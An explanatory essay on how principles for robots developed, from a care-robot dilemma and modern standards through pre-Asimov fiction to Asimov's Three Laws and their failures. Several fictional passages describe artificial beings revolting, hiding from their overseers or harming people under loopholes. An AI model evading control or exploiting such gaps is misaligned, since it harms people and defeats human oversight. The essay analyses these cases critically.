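# How principles for robots moved from fiction and futurology to practical rules

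## What is the problem of principles for robots?

Principles for robots are general statements about how robots should behave, or how people should design, sell and use them. Fiction writers drew up such rules long before engineers had machines to apply them to. Researchers, public bodies and companies now write them for machines that people can buy. An ordinary case from home care illustrates most of the difficulties.

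In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2017) used a story about an invented man, Louis, to find out what people want from a care robot. Louis is 75, lives alone, walks with sticks and falls about once a week. His Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, can usually help him up. Recently he lay in the cold for several hours, developed a bladder infection and spent days in bed while his daughters-in-law took turns to sit with him. They want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls. Louis refuses because he can usually get up and does not want them rushing round.

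Now take the story one step further. Louis owns the robot, he is on the floor, and he orders it not to call anyone.

Whether the robot should obey depends partly on what counts as harm. Lying on a cold floor for hours is plainly harmful, but a machine also harms a man, in a different way, if it overrules him in his own home. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, argue that a competent adult may decide for himself what is an emergency, and that a fall he can cope with need not be one. But they also argue that a robot should refuse to drop its user over a balcony even if he asks, since it cannot normally determine whether he is thinking clearly. Louis's order lies somewhere between these cases, because the robot may have detected the fall but not whether he is only bruised or has hit his head and is confused.

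Draper and Sorell presented the original story and three others to 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and Britain. The 123 participants were older people, relatives and friends who cared for them, and paid carers. The predominant feeling in every group was that the robot should summon help after a fall, whatever the user wanted. Most would give Louis time to get up first, and some would let him choose whom the robot contacts. One Dutch care worker suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. However, *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* reports no consensus among the older participants on when the robot must step in. The researchers wrote the stories to set values against each other and did not try to count opinions, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common any view is.

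Obedience is also difficult because people disagree about the robot's role. Participants expected the robot to obey Louis when they thought of it as a servant, but to do what a nurse would do when they thought of it as an extension of the nurse. Ownership may matter too. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink* asked readers whether a care robot should fetch alcohol for a patient who orders it, and whether the answer changes if she owns the robot. If a health authority had lent Louis his robot on the condition that it raises the alarm, his order would look more like a breach of contract than an exercise of his rights.

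The alert also tells other people something about Louis's body that he wants to keep to himself. The participants were much more relaxed about doctors and nurses having such information than about relatives having it. Louis loses privacy even before any fall, because the robot has to keep track of him all day to notice one.

It is also unclear who is to blame if the robot obeys and Louis comes to serious harm. The fault might lie with Louis, with the company that let a user switch off the alarm, or with whoever set up the robot. A French care worker in the study blamed the robot, which "should have raised the alarm". Draper and Sorell noticed that some participants pictured the robot as a person standing idly by. Unlike a person, a robot cannot pay damages or feel guilt.

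Machines of this kind are already in a few homes. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot priced at nearly $30,000, in the New Hampshire apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis. It reminds Brian, who has dementia, to eat, drink, exercise and wash. According to the University of New Hampshire's *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, a second household in the same project wanted the robot to raise an alert at night because the husband had broken a hip and might fall getting out of bed. If Brian fell and told his robot to keep quiet, his words would deserve less weight than the same words from Louis, whose mind is clear. Either the robot has to be able to distinguish the two cases, or somebody has to decide beforehand how it should respond.

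### Robots, autonomy and principles

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". In other words, a robot is a machine that senses, decides to some degree by itself, and acts on the physical world. A chatbot on a screen falls outside the definition because it moves nothing. So does a mechanical arm that a person steers from a distance, which ISO classes as a "robotic device". A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the definition. Robots in fiction usually also have a mind with wishes and fears of its own, which ISO's definition does not require.

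Louis's machine is a service robot, meaning it works outside factory production, as do robots in hospitals and warehouses. Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people, are the robots of popular imagination, but O'Brien reports that they are still far from useful in most homes and that a humanoid could trip and hurt a frail person.

ISO defines a robot's autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". This autonomy comes in degrees, which depend on how well the robot makes decisions and how little human help it needs. A factory arm that repeats a fixed path has very little. Stretch 4 has more, because it combines its cameras with sensors around the home to work out where it is and who is in the room. A Care-O-bot that learns when its user wakes and has a drink ready at that hour has still more. Philosophers of care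 use the word in a different sense when they say that Louis's autonomy deserves respect. They mean a person's capacity to choose how to live, which Draper and Sorell deny that robots have.

A principle, such as "Keep the user from serious harm", states in general terms what someone ought to do or protect, and leaves the application to judgement. A technical standard is an agreed specification for a product, detailed enough for a manufacturer to build to it and a laboratory to test against it. The European Union (2024), in its regulation on standardisation, defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification from a recognised standards body, for repeated or continuous use. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and courts enforce, and it binds people whether or not they agree with it.

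For Louis, a standard might set the number of minutes before the robot raises the alarm and describe a test with a dummy on the floor. A statute might then forbid the sale of any care robot that fails the test, which would make the voluntary standard compulsory. The focus groups suggest why turning a principle into a standard is hard. Nearly everyone could accept that the robot should call when Louis is in serious danger, but participants disagreed on the number of minutes, which a standard must specify.

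The three kinds of text are still related. Winfield and Jirotka (2018) draw a roadmap that links ethics to standards and regulation in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*. According to *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, every standard reflects some values, if only cooperation and harmonisation, while an explicitly ethical standard aims to remove or reduce a stated ethical risk, or at least draw attention to it.

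### Built-in rules, rules for people and legal status

Answers to the problem have taken three forms, and they differ in whom the rule addresses.

A built-in rule is one that the machine itself has to represent and obey. The best-known examples are Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which rank human safety above obedience to humans, and obedience above the robot's own survival. Under these laws, the robot must disobey Louis's order if leaving him on the floor would allow him to come to harm, so it has to decide what counts as harm. A timer that sends an alarm after ten minutes is also inside the machine, but it is not a built-in rule in this sense because it uses no concept of harm. A designer thought about harm months earlier and programmed in the time limit.

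Rules for people address those who design, sell, own or use robots. The British principles of 2010, set out with commentary in *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), are of this kind. Draper and Sorell propose that, in the case of Louis, the parties make an agreement before the robot enters the home. The provider explains what the robot can do, asks which functions the user wants, and tells him what he may refuse. He can normally veto sharing data with particular relatives or carers. Many of the participants had arrived at something similar by themselves, and held that someone who accepts a robot on known terms should put up with what it does. But such an agreement covers only what somebody foresaw. A user who is clear-minded when he signs may be confused two years later, and the robot will still be working to the old terms.

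The remaining form gives the robot a legal status of its own. Under proposals for an "electronic person", a robot could bear liability, much as a company can owe money and lose a lawsuit. Louis's family could then claim against the robot, which would need insurance or a fund to pay them, and nobody would have to work out whether the maker, installer or carer was at fault. Critics fear that the people behind the machine would escape responsibility. UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, called in 2017 for a ban on attributing responsibility to robots. Its principles are among the many sets listed in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019). Legal status also leaves open the original question of what the robot should do while Louis is lying there, because it only determines who pays afterwards.

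A single document can contain rules for both people and AI. The 2017 guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence place eight duties on the organization's members and add a ninth rule requiring AI to follow the same policies if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

Which form makes sense depends on what robots can do. A simple factory arm cannot recognise a person, so it cannot follow a rule about people, and every useful principle has to address the people around it. Sorell and Draper describe Care-O-bot as able to detect a fall, tell its user from a visitor, and give the user's orders more authority. That is enough to build in a crude rule of obedience, but the Three Laws require far more. Boden and colleagues ask how a robot could know all the ways in which a human might come to harm, or understand every order, when people themselves get confused about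 what instructions mean.

Focus group participants also doubted that a robot could negotiate. When Louis is stubborn, human carers explain, bargain, and come back later to try again. A fixed setting seemed attractive partly because a robot that can't do this needs a number to follow. A robot that could ask Louis whether he had hit his head, notice that his answers made no sense, and agree to wait another five minutes could work with a looser rule, closer to the principle as written. But its mistakes would be harder to predict, and a test with a dummy on the floor would reveal less about it.

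Greater ability in robots need not make people less responsible for them, however. Boden and colleagues accept that robots may learn, and that users may make them do things no designer expected, but still hold that one or more human beings are always responsible. On their view, a more capable robot changes what engineers can build into the machine but not who is responsible for it. Supporters of a legal status for robots have to show why that stops being true at some level of autonomy, and what that level is.

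### Looking ahead, and the periods of the history

The right form for principles depends on abilities that robots may or may not acquire, so anyone who writes principles is also guessing about the future. Futurology, also called futures research or horizon scanning, is the organised study of possible futures. Its practitioners gather trends and expert opinion, describe several ways things might go, and try to say which are likely and what a government or company could do about them. Draper and Sorell use such material when they cite a forecast that the number of people over 65 in Britain would grow by 12% between 2015 and 2020. A novelist can choose one future, however improbable, but her robot has to make a good story, which usually means that something goes wrong with it. Readers can fairly judge a forecast by whether it came true. Few would judge a novel that way, though it may do more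 than a forecast to shape what people expect of robots.

Until the middle of the twentieth century, rules for artificial servants belonged mainly to fiction. Between 1950 and 2000, scientists, lawyers and futurologists began to discuss them, while most working robots were still in factories. The first sets of principles for real robots appeared between 2004 and 2010. Robohub's list gives a rough idea of the pace, going straight from Asimov in 1950 to a set from 2009, and then including eight sets from 2017 alone. The list is informal, Robohub asked readers to report omissions, and many of the later entries concern AI in general, so the long gap doesn't prove that nobody was thinking about robots. From about 2012, standards bodies and lawmakers began to turn principles into more exact requirements. In the 2020s, developers returned to rules for the machine itself with robot constitutions,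 which are lists of rules in ordinary language for the AI model that controls a robot.

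## How did fiction before Asimov imagine the control of artificial servants?

Revolts are common in fiction about artificial beings before Isaac Asimov, who grew tired of stories in which a robot destroys its maker. But the older works give different reasons why people lose control of what they make, and in several of them the artificial being does exactly what somebody wants. Many later accounts leave out this variety and suggest that fiction before Asimov had no plot other than the robot destroying its maker.

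### The golem and Frankenstein's creature

The golem of Jewish folklore is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with a sacred name. In two stories about golems, the owner has a working way to stop his golem but uses it too late. In the version that Jakob Grimm published in 1808, the golem cannot speak, but it understands orders and does the housework. Its forehead bears the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", and the owner can stop it by rubbing out the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead". But the golem grows every day, and one owner lets his get so tall that he can no longer reach the word. He orders it to take off his boots. It obeys, and he rubs out the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls on him and crushes him. In a well-known story about Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, the rabbi takes the sacred name away from his golem every Friday before the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets,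 and the golem runs wild.

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), which the European Parliament mentioned two centuries later in a resolution on robots, the creature has no off switch and never serves a master. Victor Frankenstein, a student, builds it from parts he has collected in dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses, then recoils and runs away when it opens its eyes. It learns to speak by secretly watching a family in a cottage, and gathers firewood for them at night until they see it and drive it off. After killing Victor's young brother, it promises that if Victor makes it a companion, the two of them will go to South America and trouble nobody. Victor agrees, but then destroys the unfinished companion because he fears the pair would breed. The creature kills his closest friend and his bride in revenge.

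This bargain is Victor's only means of control, and he breaks it. While the creature pleads with him, Victor admits that a maker has duties towards what he makes. This is a rule for people, and probably the earliest in this line of fiction that a modern reader would recognise as a rule. But it doesn't settle what Victor should do. Before he dies, he says he owed the creature happiness but owed more to his own species, which would have had to live with a second creature and its children.

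### Butler's war on the machines

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* considered machinery as a whole rather than a single creature. Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published it as a letter in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym "Cellarius". He applied the reasoning of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to levers, clocks and steam engines. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He also argued that each generation of machines regulates itself a little better. Butler concluded that self-regulation would one day be to machines what intellect is to people, and that machines would then rule the earth.

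Butler thought people would lose control to their machines without an uprising, as more and more of them spent their lives tending and improving the machines. People would end up in the position of horses and dogs, and would probably live better than before. The machines would have good reason to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. This dependence would protect people until machines could reproduce by themselves, which Butler thought was a remote prospect.

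Butler's future machines would need no rule of conduct, because they feel no jealousy, greed or ambition and have more self-control than people. He objected to people coming second to machines at all, however well the machines treated them. His remedy was "war to the death", in which people would destroy every machine without exception. He took any objection that this was impossible as proof that people were already slaves.

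When *The Press* reprinted Butler's letter in 1935, it introduced it as the first statement of ideas that he developed in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, the Erewhonians have carried out the ban. A traveller gets into trouble there for owning a watch, and later learns that a professor once persuaded the nation that machines would supplant humanity. After a civil war, the winners destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years and made new ones a crime. They had argued for years about the cut-off date, largely because of a type of mangle that washerwomen used. A dissenting Erewhonian author holds that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies, so there is no rival race to fight and a ban is a kind of amputation.

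Butler was a satirist, so neither text is a straightforward policy proposal. In the preface to the second edition, he complained that reviewers had taken the machine chapters for an attempt to make Darwin look absurd. Even so, the Erewhonian law is recognisably a rule for people, and unusually for this literature, it works, since no machine threatens anybody in Erewhon. But the country gives up useful and harmless devices along with any dangerous ones, because its lawmakers could agree only on a cutoff date.

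### Čapek's robots and the price of labour

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair put into English in 1923. Čapek credited his brother Josef, a painter, with the word. Karel had considered a name based on the Latin for labour, but Josef suggested *roboti*, from *robota*, the forced work that a serf owed to his lord. The introduction to the English edition explains "robot" as the Czech for "worker", which loses the sense of compulsion. According to Seton Hill University's guide to the play, Selver also merged two of the Robot characters and toned down the ending.

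Čapek's Robots are made of artificial flesh, with livers and brains from vats and nerves from a spinning mill. The company that makes them sells them as the cheapest labour available. A Robot costs $150, fully dressed, and replaces two and a half workmen. Young Rossum, the engineer who designed them, left out whatever did not help with the work, including pleasure, fear and almost all pain. This also lets the company control the Robots, because a worker who wants nothing has no reason to disobey. When Domin, the general manager, threatens to have his typist Sulla cut open to prove that she is a Robot, she does not object.

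The managers have further safeguards. Now and then a Robot throws down its tools and gnashes its teeth, and any Robot that does so must go to the stamping mill. The company also keeps the formula for making Robots secret, and Domin expects this to force them to submit if they ever rebel. After hearing of the first revolt, he also thinks of building Robots of a different colour and language in each country and teaching them to hate each other.

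These safeguards fail, and the characters spend much of the third act arguing about why. Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, blames himself. Domin's wife Helena had asked him to give the Robots souls, and he secretly made a few hundred of them more irritable and more like people. Busman, the business manager, answers that only one Robot in a million was altered, which is too few to matter. He blames the number of Robots, which he thinks demand controls more than the managers do. The small proportion of altered Robots is less reassuring than he thinks, because one of them, Radius, leads the revolt. Under the strict order, Radius should already have gone to the stamping mill, but Helena took pity on him. She has also burned the formula for making Robots, so the managers have nothing left to bargain with.

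Well before the revolt, though, Robots kill people on human orders. When workers in America smashed the Robots that had taken their jobs, the workers' opponents gave the Robots guns, and governments then bought Robots as soldiers. Helena reads in a newspaper that Robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens, evidently on their commander's orders. A rule against harming people would have stopped these perfectly obedient Robots, if they could have followed it, but nobody in the play thinks of giving them one. The only general instructions on how Robots should treat people come from the rebels, who issued a manifesto ordering Robots everywhere to kill all mankind, spare the factories and go back to work.

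The proposals people do make in the play are about labour. Helena comes to the factory on behalf of the Humanity League, which has over 200,000 members and wants to protect the Robots and eventually free them. She thinks they should receive wages. The managers find this funny and ask what a Robot would buy, since nothing pleases it. They are willing to join the League because they think people should treat machines properly. Domin expects the Robots to replace human workers, but he believes that goods will become almost free and that nobody will have to work or be poor. Alquist, the builder, doubts that people will be better for not working.

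Ten years later people have stopped having children. Universities petition the company to limit production, its shareholders refuse, and governments ask for more Robots to strengthen their armies. Gall says that people would stone anyone who demanded a complete halt. Čapek shows a failure to agree on rules for people when nearly everyone with power profits from breaking them. He gives the Robots a grievance, but the play is hard to read as a warning about badly written instructions. The Robots never get beyond the purpose their makers gave them. A year after their victory they have dug up a billion tons of coal and run nine million spindles, and have no room left for the goods.

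Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) is also about labour, but the workers rebel and the film's one robot does not. Joh Fredersen, the ruler of the city, wants an excuse to use force against his workers. He tells the inventor Rotwang to give a metal robot the face of Maria, a young woman who preaches patience to them, and to send it among them as an agitator. At the robot's urging, the workers wreck the machines and flood the district where their own children live. They later burn the robot at the stake. But Fredersen never controlled the robot. It was following the plan of Rotwang, who hates Fredersen over a woman both men loved and wants to ruin him. As with Louis and his care robot, a rule of obedience is little use until somebody settles whose orders count.

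### Friendly robots in the magazines

Stories had long included helpful machines. Homer gave the lame god Hephaestus golden maidservants who help him walk. In L. Frank Baum's children's book *Ozma of Oz* (1907), Tik-Tok, a clockwork copper man, serves a little girl loyally and fails her only when he needs winding. Between 1938 and 1940, American magazines began to print stories for older readers in which the robot had feelings and deserved sympathy.

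Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1938. Dave, a mechanic, and Phil, a medical student, tinker with a household robot built to cook and clean. She develops emotions and falls in love with Dave, who avoids her at first and then marries her. Over the years Phil alters her face so that she seems to age with her husband, and when Dave dies she does not want to outlive him. The men lose control of her when she becomes more than an appliance, but del Rey treats this as a happy accident. Her devotion has much the same effect as a rule of obedience, and her freedom suits Dave because she wants to keep house for him.

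The brothers Earl and Otto Binder, who wrote together as Eando Binder, went further in "I, Robot", published in *Amazing Stories* in January 1939. The story is written as the confession of a robot, Adam Link. Dr Charles Link builds Adam in his basement and successfully raises him much like a child, teaching him to walk, talk and behave, as Victor Frankenstein failed to do with his creature. When a heavy object falls on Link and kills him, his housekeeper assumes that Adam murdered him, and armed men hunt the robot. Adam finds a copy of *Frankenstein* in the house and realises that his pursuers see him as the monster. He could fight, but he decides that a chance to explain himself is not worth several human lives and prepares to switch himself off. The Binders had evidently noticed that *Frankenstein* could mislead people about robots.

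Adam appeared in nine more stories by 1942, and the historian Dustin Abnet calls him the most popular science fiction robot of the era. In one sequel he stands trial for Link's death, so a court has to treat a machine as a defendant decades before anyone drafted a proposal for electronic persons.

Fiction before Asimov therefore included more than the revolt plot. That plot fits *R.U.R.* well and *Frankenstein* only loosely, since Victor's creature was never a servant, and it does not fit Butler, Lang, del Rey or the Binders. Robots in the magazines may well have usually turned on people, but a few famous works cannot settle this, because they are famous partly for being unusual.

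Rules of conduct for robots are much rarer in this fiction than friendly robots. The clearest is in "Adam Link's Vengeance" (1940), where Adam reflects that a robot must never kill a human of its own free will. He reaches this moral conviction himself, without Dr Link having designed it into him, so a manufacturer could not rely on the next robot to do the same. The phrase about free will also leaves a large gap, because the rule would not cover a robot that kills under somebody else's control, as Čapek's soldiers do.

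## What are Asimov's Three Laws, and what did his stories show?

Isaac Asimov's robots spare human life because their manufacturer builds the same three rules into every brain it makes, whereas Adam Link first had to reach a moral conviction. With the same rules, each robot should behave like the last. Asimov wrote about such robots from 1939 into the 1980s. In most of the stories something goes wrong despite the rules, and in several it goes wrong because the robot follows them.

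### The origin and text of the laws

Asimov wanted robots that did not turn against their makers, and he wanted this to result from their design rather than from kindness. *A Question of Responsibility* quotes a 1964 passage in which he called his robots "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he argued that a robot should meet safety standards like any other machine. He wrote that his robots were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it".

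Asimov began the first of these stories, "Robbie", in May 1939, a few days after he met the Binder brothers, whose story about Adam Link he admired. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, rejected it as too similar to del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", and another magazine printed it in 1940. Neither "Robbie" nor Asimov's next robot story, "Reason", originally contained stated laws. He assumed that robots would have safeguards of some kind.

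Asimov traced the laws to a conversation with Campbell on 23 December 1940 and gave Campbell the credit. Campbell claimed that Asimov already had the laws in his head and only needed to put them into words. Asimov's friend Randall Garrett later suggested that the two men had produced them together, and Asimov happily adopted this version. Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem "The Latest Decalogue" inspired the part of the First Law about inaction. The poem adds to the commandment against killing that nobody need go to much trouble to keep other people alive, an excuse Asimov did not want his robots to have.

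"Liar!" (1941) introduced the First Law without the other two. Herbie, a robot that can read minds because of a manufacturing error, knows what will hurt people's feelings. Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm, so it gives people the answers they want. It tells the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that a younger colleague loves her, and the mathematician Peter Bogert that he is about to become director. Herbie's brain finally breaks down when it faces a question that will hurt people whether it answers or keeps silent.

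Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, stated all three laws together for the first time. The story appeared in the March issue of *Astounding*. In order of priority, the laws are:

1. **First Law:** a robot must not injure people, and it must not let them "come to harm" by failing to act.
2. **Second Law:** a robot must follow "the orders given it by human beings", except where they "would conflict with the First Law".
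3. **Third Law:** a robot must "protect its own existence", provided that this "does not conflict with the First or Second Laws".

Asimov collected nine of the stories in *I, Robot* (1950) and revised the early ones to fit. In the new version of "Robbie", a father tells his nervous wife that the First Law makes it "a mathematical impossibility" for their daughter's robot nursemaid to hurt anyone. The stories differ on how deeply the laws are embedded. In the early ones, the laws are safeguards that engineers add and can alter. In later ones, they are part of the mathematics of the "positronic" brain, the fictional device that all his robots have. A character in *The Caves of Steel* (1954) thinks it would take a century to work out a brain without them.

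Asimov offered two justifications for the laws. In "Evidence" (1946), Calvin argues that they match what people expect of each other. A decent person avoids hurting others, defers to proper authorities such as doctors, and looks after himself. Someone who does all this might be a robot or just "a very good man". The comparison fits the Second Law badly, because Asimov's robots must obey nearly any order from anybody, while a good man follows a doctor's instructions only about medicine. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a study of the stories for computer professionals, Clarke (1993) points out that the laws give no priority even to a robot's owner, so a passer-by can cancel her orders.

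In 1981, forty years after the conversation with Campbell, Asimov wrote that he deserved no praise for the laws, because they apply to every tool that people use. A tool has to be safe, do its job as long as it can do so safely, and survive being used unless the job or somebody's safety requires it to break. A hammer has a handle to protect the user's grip, a safety switch cuts off a drill when current may be passing through the person holding it, and a fuse is supposed to burn out.

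This is a sensible account of good design, but it leaves out two unusual features of the Three Laws. The words "through inaction" have no equivalent for tools, since no one expects a hammer to prevent accidents elsewhere in the workshop. The Three Laws are also built into the robot, which has to interpret them for itself, whereas the laws of tools are rules for their designers.

### How Speedy got stuck

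"Runaround" takes place on Mercury in 2015. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have come to reopen an abandoned mining station. The banks of photocells that protect them from the sun are failing, and they need a kilogram of selenium to repair the cells. Donovan sends their only modern robot, SPD-13 or "Speedy", to a pool of selenium seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back. Donovan has tracked its radio signal and found that it is moving in a rough circle around the pool. It has gone around four times in two hours.

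The men cannot walk there because their suits protect them from direct sunlight for only about twenty minutes, so they ride through the mine's tunnels on two huge, slow robots left over from an expedition ten years earlier. To convince a frightened public that these robots were safe, their makers built them to move only with a human on their shoulders. When the men get near Speedy and call it, the robot staggers, recites Gilbert and Sullivan, invites them to play a game and runs off.

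Powell works out what has happened from three facts. Donovan gave the order casually, telling Speedy that they needed some selenium and where it was, then adding "Go get it", with no hint that their lives depended on it. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so the manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law. And nobody knew that volcanic gas was seeping out of the ground at the pool, containing carbon monoxide that would corrode the robot's iron body.

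Powell explains that each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and that these potentials push against each other. The order drives Speedy towards the pool, while the danger drives it back more strongly the closer it gets. Where the two are equal, the robot runs round the pool on what Powell calls "the locus of all points of potential equilibrium". He says the same conflict has disabled half the pathways in its brain, making it act drunk.

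Donovan suggests increasing the danger to drive Speedy out of its circle. The station has plenty of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated. The men spend hours fetching jars of the acid, and their robots throw two, which burst behind Speedy. It runs from the gas towards the men, then slows down, turns and drifts back to its old path. Powell realises that even seven tons of acid would have failed, because "we can only change the position of balance".

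He decides to use the First Law. He walks into the sun until he is too far from the shade to get back by himself, and calls to Speedy that he is dying. The old robot he was riding comes after him, although it has no rider and he orders it to stay away. Speedy hesitates, recites another line of Gilbert and Sullivan, and then recovers and carries him to the shade. Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool, this time with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in just over 42 minutes.

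### A model of the balance

A little algebra shows why the acid fails. Let *r* be Speedy's distance from the source of the gas. Suppose that the order pulls the robot inwards with a constant strength *O*, and that the danger pushes it outwards with a strength of *D/r*, which grows as the robot gets closer. *D* stands for both the amount of gas and the robot's caution. The net pull inwards is then

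*O* − *D/r*

and this is zero when *r* = *D/O*. If the robot strays further out, the push weakens and the order pulls it back in. If it strays further in, the push becomes stronger than the order and drives it out again. The balance is therefore stable, and a small disturbance does not release the robot.

Asimov gives no values for the potentials, so the values here are illustrative. If *O* = 4 and *D* = 6, with distance in miles, the robot circles at a radius of 6/4 = 1.5 miles. Each lap is about 9.4 miles, so four laps in two hours require a speed of about 19 miles an hour. The robot can easily run that fast, since Powell estimates that it can cover sixty miles in the time the old robots take to cover four.

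If the selenium begins 0.2 miles from the gas, an urgent order with *O* = 40 moves the balance point to 0.15 miles, so Speedy can reach the selenium. A robot with a tenth of Speedy's caution (*D* = 0.6) would have the same balance point even with Donovan's casual order. Either the weak order or the strengthened Third Law might therefore have been harmless on its own.

The acid raises *D*. If *D* goes from 6 to 8, the circle widens from 1.5 miles to 2, then shrinks back to 1.5 as the gas disperses. However large *D* becomes, the order balances it at some distance. To free the robot, the men need a force that does not depend on the robot's distance from the pool, and Powell supplies one by putting himself in danger.

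The model explains the size of the circle but not why Speedy runs around it. The forces balance at every point on the circle, so the robot could just as well stand still. The model also implies that a firm new order should work, since it would increase *O*. Asimov needs Speedy's drunkenness to rule this out, because otherwise Powell could solve the problem by shouting a new order.

### Priorities or weights?

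Speedy would not circle the pool if it followed the laws exactly as Asimov wrote them. The Third Law applies only where self-protection does not conflict with the other two. Turning back conflicts with Donovan's order, so the Third Law should have no influence. Under this strict priority, a robot compares its options by the First Law, uses the Second only to decide between options that are equal under the First, and uses the Third only if they are still equal. Even a casual order would then outweigh any amount of danger to the robot, and Speedy would walk straight into the gas.

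A robot that expected to fall apart on the way back would have a reason under the Second Law to try another pool, since a wrecked robot can't deliver selenium. But it would be protecting itself in order to obey, and it would have no reason to keep circling.

The laws in the story therefore work as weights, and Powell explains that their potentials settle conflicts between them. Usually the potential for obedience is higher than the one for self-protection, and the robot behaves as if the priority were strict. In Speedy, the manufacturer's changes and Donovan's tone of voice have made the two potentials equal. The First Law also looks like a very large weight rather than an automatic override. Although Powell insists that the other two laws cannot outweigh it, he is not certain that it will work on Speedy, and the robot hesitates.

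The manufacturer had a good reason for using weights. Clarke notes that under strict priority, a robot apparently has to dismantle itself if somebody tells it to. Few companies would buy such an expensive machine if any bystander could order it to destroy itself. In Asimov's later novels, robots on planets other than Earth have a stronger Third Law for this reason, and they question an order to destroy themselves until they hear a legitimate reason for it. But a robot with weights can get stuck between two laws, and predicting what it will do requires knowing the weights as well as the wording of the laws.

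Clarke compares Speedy to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. He suggests that a robot should recognise such a deadlock and either choose at random or move a short distance in any direction and reconsider. Moving a short distance would save the donkey, since one pile would then be nearer, but not Speedy, because any small move creates a force pushing it back. Choosing at random would work if the robot then kept to its choice, as the more advanced robots in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) do.

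Donovan could have avoided the problem much more simply by telling Speedy that the men would die without the selenium. The First Law should then have sent the robot into the gas from the beginning. That law was as strong as ever during those first five hours, but it had no effect because Speedy did not know that anybody was in danger.

### What happens when somebody changes the First Law

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the engineers have a practical reason for weakening the First Law. Researchers at a base on an asteroid sometimes work in gamma radiation that is harmless if they leave in time. The robots cannot be sure the researchers will leave, so they rush in to rescue them, and the radiation destroys the robots' brains. The company therefore supplies several robots whose First Law forbids them to injure people but does not require them to protect people from harm, so they leave the researchers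 alone.

Susan Calvin sees that the remaining half of the law is weaker than it looks. Suppose a modified robot drops a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it is fast enough to catch it. Because of that knowledge, letting go does not count as injuring him. Once the weight is falling, the robot can decide not to catch it. The weight then kills the man, but the shortened law permits this because the robot has merely failed to act. The full law also prohibits harm through inaction, so the robot would have to catch the weight, and dropping it would be safe.

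An irritated researcher tells one of the modified robots to get lost, and it obeys by hiding among 62 robots that look the same. Neither its appearance nor its answers to questions distinguish it from the others. Calvin then sets a test that puts her in apparent danger, with what seems to be deadly radiation between her and the robots. An ordinary robot will not destroy itself in a rescue that cannot succeed, so the others stay where they are. The missing robot has learned at the base to tell kinds of radiation apart, so it recognises the radiation as harmless infrared and moves. Clarke takes the story as an argument for inspecting robots to check that they contain the laws their makers claim.

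The engineers' original complaint was about a real problem. A robot that tries to prevent every risk is useless around people who accept some risk as part of their work, and Louis would not want one either. Removing the clause was a bad solution. A better one would have to tell the robot which risks people may take, which would make the law longer.

### Harm that no robot can see

*The Naked Sun* (1957) shows how robots that follow the First Law could still be used to commit murder. Investigating a death on Solaria, a planet with few people and millions of robots, the detective Elijah Baley realises that a murderer could tell one robot to put a chemical into a glass of milk and another to serve the milk to the victim. The first robot would not know that anyone was going to drink the poison, and the second would not know that the milk contained it, so neither would knowingly break the law.

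Baley accuses the robot makers of misleading the public by leaving words out of the law. He argues that it forbids only harm that a robot causes "to its knowledge". This correction makes the law accurate but much less reassuring, because a robot could still kill people unknowingly, and anyone who controls what a robot knows can get around the law. Baley also imagines a warship with a robot brain and no crew. If the brain assumes that other ships have no crews either, it can destroy crewed ships without knowingly harming anyone.

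In "Lenny" (1958), a man pretends to attack a robot with a damaged mind, and the robot pushes him away and breaks his arm because it does not know that bones break. Clarke concludes from such examples that a law cannot control a robot unless the robot's senses, knowledge and reasoning are good enough to apply it. Even excellent senses would not prevent the poisoning, because the robot serving the milk can see only a glass of milk. It would have to ask where the milk came from, or the robots would have to tell each other everything they do. But a robot that asked such questions before every errand would be hard to live with, and people on Solaria use robots so that they don't have to explain themselves.

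### Who counts as human

The laws protect "human beings" without defining them. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Solarians have taught some of their robots that only a person who speaks with a Solarian accent is human, so the First Law does not stop these robots from killing foreigners. The law's wording is unchanged, and an inspector who checked it would find nothing wrong. One robot in the novel concludes that the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be".

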